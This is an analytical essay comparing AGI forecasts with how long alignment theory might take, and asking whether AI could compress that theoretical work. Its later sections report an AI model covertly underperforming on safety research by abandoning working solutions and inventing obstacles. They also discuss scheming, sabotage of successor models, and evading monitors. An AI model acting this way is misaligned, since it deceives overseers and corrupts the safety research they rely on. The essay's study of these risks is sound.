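*The Plan 2025 Update* (2025) describes Wentworth and Lorell's central idea so far, natural latents, which is meant to explain why different minds would summarize the world in the same way. In a box of gas, collisions soon wipe out everything an observer knew about the molecules except a few quantities, such as their total energy. A human and an alien would therefore both do best by keeping track of those quantities. Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a major foothold, but say they don't yet know what the next one will look like.

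Their readers disagreed about how much progress this was. One thought that most of the work was still to come and that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts, though this reader could imagine lowering the number to 1,000. Another strongly disputed the count and rated Wentworth's broader thinking about alignment very highly, but also doubted that the mathematics was much progress toward a solution. Both were judging the same published work, so even well-informed readers can't tell whether the theory is a third finished or barely begun.

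Vanessa Kosoy is more relaxed about the deadline. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo asked when researchers need to solve the problem. Kosoy answered that a solution in five years would be better than one in ten, and ten better than twenty, but that AI capable of threatening human existence was realistically still "multiple decades" away. Kosoy was estimating the time available, not how long the theory would take. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out Kosoy's program, which builds on the mathematics of machine learning. In the interview, Kosoy named a shortage of theorists as the main bottleneck, which suggests more faith in hiring than Soares has.

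At the pessimistic end, another alignment researcher, writing on LessWrong, compared the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon, with most agent foundations research resembling the work of mathematicians slowly building toward calculus. That work will matter a great deal, the researcher wrote, but it takes "a really really long time". The researcher hoped that some other approach, still unknown to anyone, could solve alignment within 50 years.

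The forecasts for the theory range from eight years to 50 or more, and the shortest came from Wentworth, who has since lost much of his confidence. If AGI is 20 years away, the theory would arrive in time under some of these forecasts and too late under others. If AGI is five years away, the theory would arrive too late even under Wentworth's original estimate.

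## How did MIRI's estimate of the time left shrink?

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather unaligned AI be due by default in 2055 than in 2035. This was not a formal forecast, but the dates suggest the timescale he had in mind. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI considered smarter-than-human AI to be probably decades away. By the fall of 2023, the median MIRI researcher in a staff poll expected AGI in nine years.

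Some of that fall comes from the passing of time, since 2035 was 22 years away in 2013 and 12 years away in 2023. The poll's median implies a date of 2032, which is only three years before 2035, the date Yudkowsky hoped to avoid, but 23 years before 2055, the date he wanted.

### AlphaGo and the first revision

In April 2017, before Google researchers published the transformer design behind large language models, MIRI reported that its research staff, on average, gave moderately higher odds to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They didn't agree on a date, and collectively they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

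MIRI shortened its estimate partly because AGI had become the stated goal of leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability. MIRI also expected the excitement to draw more of the best talent into AI, in both the current generation and the next.

The rest came from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Within a few months it went from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI's staff didn't consider AlphaGo a large conceptual advance. DeepMind had scaled up existing techniques to a game that people find very hard, and had met surprisingly few obstacles. The staff therefore lowered their estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other fields.

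Go is a narrow basis for that conclusion. It has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice against itself as many times as needed. Most intellectual work has none of these features. Estimating a date from the number of missing ideas also requires a guess about how often ideas come. If one comes every five years, needing three instead of six shortens the wait by 15 years, but if the last one is very hard, needing fewer may barely shorten it.

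At that point MIRI was still talking about years of theory rather than decades. It planned to publish an explanation of why alignment might require "a major multi-year investment of research effort", and it thought such an investment might come close to being enough. By 2022, Soares was using pieces of research that took 25 years each as his example. So the theory came to look late both because MIRI's leaders expected AGI sooner and because they expected the theory to take longer.

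In November 2018 Nate Soares wrote that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress" and that haste was essential. He added that they were quite uncertain when the deadline would come. OpenAI announced GPT-2 three months later.

### What the language models added

GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in text from the web, yet it could write coherent paragraphs, answer some questions and make crude summaries. This suggested that AGI might not need a separate insight for each ability, because one simple training task could produce many.

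In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. They measured a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, and found that it fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power *C*. For computing power spent in the best way, the relation was roughly

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

so ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 11 percent. The trends held over several orders of magnitude. Developers could now plan to buy a given improvement instead of waiting for somebody to think of it. The laws didn't tell them which abilities would come with a lower loss, or whether the trends would continue all the way to AGI.

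GPT-3 tested the idea in mid-2020. It was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and had nearly the same design, yet it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 did poorly. Many people would have expected this improvement to require a new idea, but it came from scale. GPT-3 still could not carry out long projects or retain what it learned from experience, and it was unclear whether scale would also bring those abilities.

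In December 2020, MIRI stopped focusing mainly on its 2017 research directions. It described the alignment field as "working under a deadline", but gave no date. Its leaders reasoned that if work was going slowly enough, they would do better to drop it for projects with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems.

### Odds without a date

In 2021, Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85 percent. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year it hasn't arrived yet, these odds give a median of about 2039, though Soares didn't say that the yearly odds were constant. He had no particular project in mind that seemed close to AGI, but he stressed that he wouldn't be very shocked to hear of one. He thought the news might come in two years, or ten, or twenty.

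His reasons concerned AI's overall progress more than any single system. Fifteen years earlier, people had argued that AGI was far off because AI couldn't recognize images, play Go or help programmers, and it could now do all three. He thought the history of invention showed that experts can name specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far away. He believed AI had left that stage a few years before, and that the barriers people still named were intangible. He had also tried to adjust his expectations so that progress would be faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, which led him to expect a lot of rapid progress.

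The argument from vanished hurdles is weaker than it looks, as Soares partly recognized. He noted that the world can look much the same whether a technology is close or still a little far away. People may also fail to name the remaining hurdles because they don't understand intelligence well enough, and MIRI itself believes the field lacks that understanding.

That year MIRI's researchers debated other forecasters in a series of chatroom conversations, which MIRI (2021) published with little editing. Paul Christiano thought that the world essentially had the technology for AGI already, in systems such as GPT-3, and needed only to scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that the discovery would probably take people by surprise.

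Christiano thought fewer ideas were missing than Yudkowsky did, but he expected a gradual process lasting decades, while Yudkowsky thought something important was missing and wouldn't rule out finding it soon. Evidence that AI needs few new ideas therefore doesn't necessarily mean it will arrive early, because scaling takes time too. But if few ideas are needed, the date depends less on luck and more on how fast people spend money.

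Yudkowsky also rejected the most detailed forecast then available. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system using comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. Her central date was around 2050. Yudkowsky argued in a fictional dialogue that such methods are useless for predicting when AGI will come. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report offered a soft upper limit on the date, not a best guess. Soares considered estimates of this kind fairly conservative, partly because he didn't expect AGI to need as much computation as a brain.

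### The poll of 2023

ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, appeared in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In its 2024 update, MIRI wrote that both were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The staff already had short timelines, but these systems made it seem more plausible to some of them that people could build AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. This went well beyond MIRI's 2017 revision, which lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs were missing but didn't suggest that the number might be zero.

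The fall 2023 poll covered most MIRI researchers and used the definition of AGI from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were under ten years, but one researcher gave 52, which accounts for much of the difference between the two averages. Without that answer, the mean would be 10.4 years if ten people took part, or 12.6 if twenty did.

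In the update, MIRI described AGI within a few years as "a very live possibility" and a wait of 30 years or more as no longer likely, though it acknowledged a lot of uncertainty. A small staff who share many assumptions can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is better evidence of what MIRI believed than of when AGI will come.

Soares's more recent decision to stop saving for retirement shows how much risk he sees in the next decade, but it isn't a forecast of the year AGI will arrive.

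### A nearer deadline and a different target

MIRI noted in 2017 that, under these revised estimates, there was less time to finish the theory and AGI was more likely to share features with the machine learning of the time. The two tend to go together because anyone who builds AGI soon will probably use existing methods.

How much time theorists have and how well their theory fits AGI can also vary independently. If AGI takes until 2060 and still comes from training neural networks, theorists have decades to work, but their theory has to apply to systems whose goals nobody wrote down. If somebody builds AGI in 2030 on a transparent new design, theorists have very little time, but a theory of idealized reasoning might fit the result well.

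MIRI responded to the second consequence in two ways. In 2016 it began a research agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, alongside agent foundations. With its 2017 research directions, it also looked for an alternative to gradient descent that somebody could use to build an AGI that people understood. The search was a reasonable response to the opacity of neural networks, but it became less promising as the deadline got closer. MIRI would have had to find the alternative, which wasn't meant to match machine learning's performance, and then persuade developers to adopt it over a method that already worked and was attracting enormous investment.

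The change of target is less of a problem for a theory of minds in general, because such a theory should also cover neural networks. The change may even help, since researchers can test ideas on systems related to the eventual AGI. Work that had to wait for those systems could have begun in earnest around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. But starting later leaves fewer years, so any calculation of the gap should also account for the delay.

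### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Recent forecasts are mostly shorter than MIRI's poll, but they refer to different events. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has made forecasts for three milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
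- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI does virtually every task better than top human experts, and could automate all white-collar work.

The last of these comes closest to AGI, although beating top experts is harder than matching ordinary people.

In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved only slightly earlier over the summer, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). At that point Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

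The next revision, on November 10, was abrupt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

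The forecasters then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent trend without further acceleration gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the speed-ups that researchers reported in their own work gave the middle of 2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the group's existing model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's figure. That date deserves the least trust, because it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters couldn't work out what was wrong with the model.

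Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but soon grew uncomfortable with that position. Two objections in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) matter most here. The first is that we can infer little from faster AI research about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may depend on collecting data from fields outside AI research, and more automated researchers wouldn't necessarily speed up that collection.

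His second objection is that AI may not have caused most of the acceleration, since Anthropic could also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model, doubling that power relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Staff at Anthropic reported in informal polls that AI made them as much as 12 times as fast, but Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. The median researcher at OpenAI would give up 40 percent of the team to use the best current AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts into a gain of only about 1.3 times.

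The comparison with OpenAI probably understates the total benefit, since the older model was already useful. Tadepalli disputes only the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. The cause matters because a speed-up from AI should grow as AI improves, while one from computing power lasts only as long as the company can keep buying more. His argument is a good reason to doubt that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI after 2035.

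Others give dates between these positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for a year and a half that AI models lacked basic learning abilities they would need to be productive, but Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.

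Christiano has moved furthest from his 2021 position. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary by Patel that puts Christiano's estimate at a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

The longest of these forecasts, a median date of 2040 for full automation, comes from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo in late November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the forecast. Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo expects this feedback loop to speed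 up progress a great deal, but Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to justify much confidence that it would last long.

Recent results support the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had mostly underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

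Most of these misses were about mathematics, programming and revenue. Forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now were right. The record therefore supports an early date for automated AI research more strongly than an early date for automating everything.

### How late would the theory be?

If work on a theory starts in year *S* and takes *L* years, and AGI arrives in year *A*, the theory is *S* + *L* − *A* years late. A theory that was started in 2014, when MIRI published its agenda, and took 25 years would be finished in 2039. It would be seven years late if AGI arrived in 2032, as the 2023 poll's median implies.

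The table varies the arrival date and the date the useful work began. The last column gives the longest time a theory could have taken to develop if work on it had started in 2014 and still finished on time.

| Arrival | Basis for the date | 25-year theory from 2014 | 25-year theory from 2020 | Longest theory from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2055 | Yudkowsky's preferred default, 2013 | 16 years early | 10 years early | 41 years |
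| 2035 | The default he hoped to avoid | 4 years late | 10 years late | 21 years |
| 2039 | Soares's 2021 odds, spread evenly | Same year | 6 years late | 25 years |
| 2032 | Median of the 2023 poll | 7 years late | 13 years late | 18 years |
| 2038 | Mean of the 2023 poll | 1 year late | 7 years late | 24 years |
| 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | 12 years late | 18 years late | 13 years |
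| 2030 | Patel, superintelligence | 9 years late | 15 years late | 16 years |
| 2040 | Erdil, full automation | 1 year early | 5 years late | 26 years |

Anyone who believed in 2013 that AGI would arrive in 2035 and that the theory would take 25 years should already have expected the theory to be late. For that person, the revisions after AlphaGo and GPT-4 only lengthened the expected delay. They mattered more to someone who expected the theory to take somewhat less time. A theory that needed 20 years would have been ready before 2035, but not before 2032.

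How long the theory takes to develop matters more than which forecast is used. The current dates in the table span 13 years, from 2027 to 2040, while theorists' estimates of the time needed run from eight years to 50 or more. Work begun in 2014 would have finished in 2024 if it took 10 years, before every date in the table. If it took 50 years, it would finish in 2064, after all of them.

The starting date is also debatable. Yudkowsky turned to alignment around 2003, and 25 years from then is 2028. But if the work advanced only from 2013 to 2020, the eight years when foundational research was MIRI's main focus, then 17 years remain. A team that resumed it in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2043.

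A theory finished before the median date for AGI could still come too late. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2040, a theory due in 2039 has only slightly better than even odds of coming first. The relevant deadline may also be earlier than full automation. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would put people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the theory has to be ready before automated researchers take over AI development, which could happen years before AI automates the rest of the economy.

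Careful developers might gain a little time by holding back the first AGI. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected somebody else to build another between three months and two years later. A 25-year theory begun in 2014 would be finished in 2039, so two extra years would be enough if the first AGI arrived in 2038, but not if it arrived in 2032. Engineers would also need time to use the theory. If that took five years, the theory would be in time for only one date in the table, 2055.

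## Could AI do decades of theoretical work in a few years?

Those dates are all based on the theory advancing at the speed of human thought. The progress that brings AGI closer may also produce AI systems that think faster than people, and a mind ten times as fast would get through 25 years of consecutive steps in 2.5. This is the strongest current challenge to MIRI's argument because it holds even if the work is serial. The only disagreement is over whether AI can compress the decades enough.

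The answer depends on how fast AI can work through a single chain of thought. A thousand copies of an AI system working on separate problems would have the same limits as a larger staff. But AI has advantages in serial work too. A system that thought no faster than a person but never stopped could do about four years of full-time work in one year, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes up about 2,000. Soares's other delay, the wait for a new generation of researchers, could also shrink, since developers now release new models every few months. But a model trained on a field's writings may absorb the field's bad concepts along with its good ones, and every copy would then have the same blind spots.

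How much speed is enough depends on the window between AI that can do the research and AI that people can no longer correct. If that window lasts one year, a 25-year theory needs thought 25 times as fast as ours. It needs more if people have to do some of the steps themselves. When people do a share *h* of the chain and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the theory takes

25 × (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*) years.

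Amdahl's law applies here too, with human work as the part that nobody can speed up. The table shows how fast the AI would have to be.

| Share of the chain that people do | One-year window | 2.5-year window | Five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 times | 10 times | 5 times |
| 2 percent | 49 times | 12 times | 5.4 times |
| 4 percent | No speed is enough | 16 times | 6 times |
| 10 percent | No speed is enough | No speed is enough | 9 times |

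If humans must do 4 percent of 25 years of theoretical work, their share takes one year and uses up a one-year window. The challenge therefore depends on which parts of the work AI can take over completely.

Those parts are easy to separate in Turing's work on computability. He defined "mechanical procedure" and proved a result about it, but somebody also had to judge whether the definition captured what people had meant by the phrase. Church had proposed a different definition that turned out to be mathematically equivalent, yet the logician Kurt Gödel rejected Church's and accepted Turing's. A proof could not have settled the question for Gödel, because he was comparing a formal definition with an informal idea.

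### Proving what somebody has already stated

AI has made major progress on proofs. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the conjecture using two functions of a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, the determinant still mixes plus and minus signs, while the permanent has only plus signs.

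The minus signs allow a shortcut. The number of steps needed for the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid grows only as a polynomial, meaning a fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent if one may use only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)),

where *c* is a positive constant. A polynomial *n*^*k* is the same as 2^(*k* × log *n*), so the power of 4/3 is enough to outgrow every polynomial. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

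Aaronson also points out that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research program that had been assembling advanced algebra and geometry to attack this question since about 2001. Anyone who had used that program's pace to estimate the serial time required would have been timing an approach that turned out to be unnecessary.

On the same day as the two proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the network's size, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the problem. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically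 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

These successes are part of a broader pattern. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI has not mostly been solving problems that need only a single counterexample.

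Bergal's curve for older conjectures has a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, resolving 32 of 100 problems would take about 65 years, so resolving them in six months was about 130 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ. It also measures how many problems the whole field resolves, which is only weak evidence of how fast AI can work through one long chain of steps that each depend on the last.

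Evidence about single problems is more relevant, and it also suggests that AI could work quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. The average result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Specialists had worked on many of these problems for years. If all of a theory's remaining steps were like these problems, the time needed for thinking would hardly matter.

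But the 372 came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, a success rate of about one in eleven. Someone who needs one particular theorem faces worse odds than someone who would be happy with any of the 4,000. Newer models will presumably do better, though some famous problems may remain unsolved. Lance Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

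### Finding the right definition

AI can invent new mathematical objects when a proof needs them. One of the October results proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. Aaronson reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* that she found the AI had built its proof on "some alien craziness", a new kind of code unlike the ones her field uses.

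The AI could tell when the code was good enough because the proof of the conjecture either went through or didn't. Researchers looking for a definition of agency have no such test. Nobody has stated the theorem that the right definition would make provable, and many true theorems can be proved about a bad definition.

Even a well-known problem can need some interpretation before anyone can solve it. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguously. Before listing each one online, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version from Erdős's wording (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

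Fast proofs could still speed up the search for definitions. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants to give AI safety definitions as precise as cryptography's. It expects definitions to emerge alongside the systems built on them. Designing a protocol can reveal a missing concept, and an impossibility proof can lead researchers to restate the problem. MIRI's logical induction is an example from agent foundations. The idea that no efficient bettor should be able to exploit a reasoner became much more convincing once Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that met this standard and showed that many other good properties followed from the standard.

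With AI, a theorist who now needs months to work out the consequences of a definition might do it in an afternoon. If such work takes up 80 percent of the time in developing a theory over 25 years, and AI reduces that part to almost nothing, the theory would still take about five years. The true share is unknown, but Muehlhauser's history of causality suggests it is low, since philosophy took up nearly all the time in that case.

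John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on natural latents, have described trying to use AI for this sort of research. The discussion began in March 2026, before most of the mathematical results above. About once a day, they tried to give some of their work to a language model. They found that the models were best at finding relevant known facts, and occasionally combined a few into a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. For anything novel, the models were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

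Programming was different, since Anthropic's coding tool had begun to speed up their experiments dramatically. When another participant asked whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, were better at novel theory, the reply was that it was too early to tell, though both were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

This is the experience of one small team, and it is now dated. The fact that a model was useless for new theory in the spring may not be much evidence about one that helped to settle VP ≠ VNP in November. The team's experience does show that models' usefulness in this area didn't rise in step with their usefulness in programming.

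A later project used AI for a neighboring theory, singular learning theory, which studies how a neural network's behavior depends on the geometry of its possible settings. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution, an AI safety startup, had agents write a computer-checked proof of a theorem the theory relies on, called resolution of singularities. The theorem comes from algebraic geometry and is about replacing shapes that have sharp points or crossings with smooth ones.

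The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of the learning theory. But a researcher had first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps and closely followed the existing literature. The theorem dates from 1964, and the learning theory that uses it already existed. Resolution sped up the work of making known ideas exact, which is valuable to theorists, but agent foundations is stuck on a different step.

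### Telling good research from bad

To replace human theorists entirely, AI would also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In August, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

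With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and picking the best of several models overstates its skill. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The same Astra model had just supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm. So a model can be very good at solving problems and still fail to identify the research that experts consider promising.

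People match the expert labels only 77 percent of the time, and where they disagree, the experts may not be right. A model could therefore score badly because its taste is poor or because it detects something the experts missed. *TASTE* can't be used to distinguish these cases, and a person deciding whether to trust the model couldn't distinguish them either.

AI did much better when the researchers supplied a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

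That is direct evidence that AI can do useful alignment research, at least when success can be measured numerically. People had already chosen the ten failures and decided how to measure them. The equivalent for a foundational theory would be defining "deception" for a mind of any design, including designs nobody has built yet. The agents also worked on small models, where a method that backfires does no harm, so the experiment does not show whether the methods would work on a system capable enough to notice what its trainers were measuring.

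The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew this distinction most carefully in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, which sorts research by how people can check it. In some work, researchers only have to make a number go up. Most science is less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics still expose mistakes, and people have a good record of evaluating it. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they often disagree for generations. His standard example is philosophy, but he also includes work on the nature of agency and attempts to formalize the concepts that alignment needs, which covers most of agent foundations.

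Carlsmith's plan is to automate the checkable research first. Vast numbers of AIs could then run experiments on how to evaluate the rest. They might test whether people judge arguments more accurately after hearing two AI systems debate them, or develop tools for reading a system's internal workings so that people know when to trust it. He aims first for what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would count as one.

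He is cautiously optimistic that reaching this point won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to need some such advances, but by then AI would be doing much of the work. Some people think that aligning a superintelligence takes extremely deep understanding, as rocketry did. He replies by asking how much of rocketry consisted of ideas that neither experiments nor mathematics could check, and the answer is presumably very little. This is a good reply to the view that experiments can't lead to deep theory. It is a weaker reply to Beth in Yudkowsky's dialogue, who worries that the decisive test comes only once, after the rocket is too high to steer.

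### Would the AI have to be aligned already?

MIRI's leaders have a more basic objection to leaving alignment to AI. They argue that any AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, so people would have to align it before they could rely on its answer. If they are right, faster AI thinking doesn't help, because people would need the theory before they could safely ask an AI to develop it.

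Carlsmith discusses a strong version of this view, that any AI doing serious science at the level of the best humans would be a schemer by default. A schemer is a system that pretends to cooperate while working to gain power. One argument is that such science takes long-term planning, which would give the system its own goals. He answers that a field can have a long-term goal without every contributor sharing it, and that AI could do many of the tasks while pursuing only short-term goals.

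The mathematical results count against the strong version, because systems have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics while their developers could still direct and retrain them. MIRI's position could still be right, because mathematics doesn't require much understanding of people, whereas alignment research requires thinking about psychology, strategy and computer security. Carlsmith grants that those subjects are more dangerous for an AI to work on.

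Even a scheming AI could be useful for proofs, because a proof checker such as Lean, which was used for most of the 2026 certificates, applies the same test whoever wrote the proof. But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it comes with. Leech and colleagues noted in October that people still had to compare OpenAI's formal statements with the original problems. This is usually manageable for a conjecture, but it is the whole difficulty for a definition of "safe", where a scheming AI could offer a definition with a small omission and a flawless proof. MIRI's objection is therefore weakest for proofs and strongest for the parts of theory that AI hasn't yet shown it can do.

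The usual reply is "alignment escape velocity", the idea that each aligned AI can help people align its slightly more capable successor. One optimist compared this to mathematical induction and thought the first step was already in place because current models behave well. A researcher at Anthropic agreed that this was the main plan and gave it a reasonable chance of working, but thought the capability gap between successive models was growing. Anthropic also still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

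Whether the gap between successive models is growing depends on how it is measured. The length of the tasks that AI can finish has grown exponentially, which suggests that the gap is growing, but ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen by roughly constant amounts, which suggests that it is staying the same. Neither scale measures how hard it is for one model to detect that the next is misaligned, which is what matters here.

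The researcher's deeper worry was sabotage. A misaligned model could help design a successor that shared its goals, without having to seize power itself, through changes as small as reversing the sign of an experimental result. The risk also accumulates with each handover from one model to the next. If each handover has an independent 95 percent chance of preserving alignment, ten in a row succeed about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the figure is about 90 percent. In practice a failure might not be final, because people could go back to the previous model if they noticed the problem.

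### Work that is worse than it looks

In November 2026 OpenAI published a case in which its monitors mostly failed to notice a model underperforming on safety research. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during this research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a follow-up test in which the model did matched coding tasks, described as either capabilities research or safety research. It completed about 16 percent of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10 percent under the safety description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

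OpenAI linked the drop, which wasn't a bid for power, to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. It thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of those cases. Work on agent foundations might raise fewer such doubts. OpenAI also found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but didn't find the exact cause.

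The delay itself would be tolerable. If AI did theory at ten-sixteenths of its full speed, a 2.5-year job would take four years. Misleading results would do more harm. A theorist who hears that an approach has failed will usually drop it, and if the reported obstacle didn't exist, the field may lose years on worse approaches. OpenAI could detect the problem because it had coding tasks with known answers and could give the model the same task twice, but nobody could run that comparison on the search for a concept that may not exist.

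### Could people take it in?

Even if the AI is honest and the theory is correct, people may still have to understand the theory before they stake their lives on it. When Aaronson wrote about OpenAI's October release, hardly anyone had yet understood any of the 372 results. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI. The paper cited irrelevant work and didn't explain why its methods got around known obstacles.

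The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the conference now limits each author to five submissions, lists submissions publicly with their authors' names, and requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The last two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for the next one had 1,665 by November.

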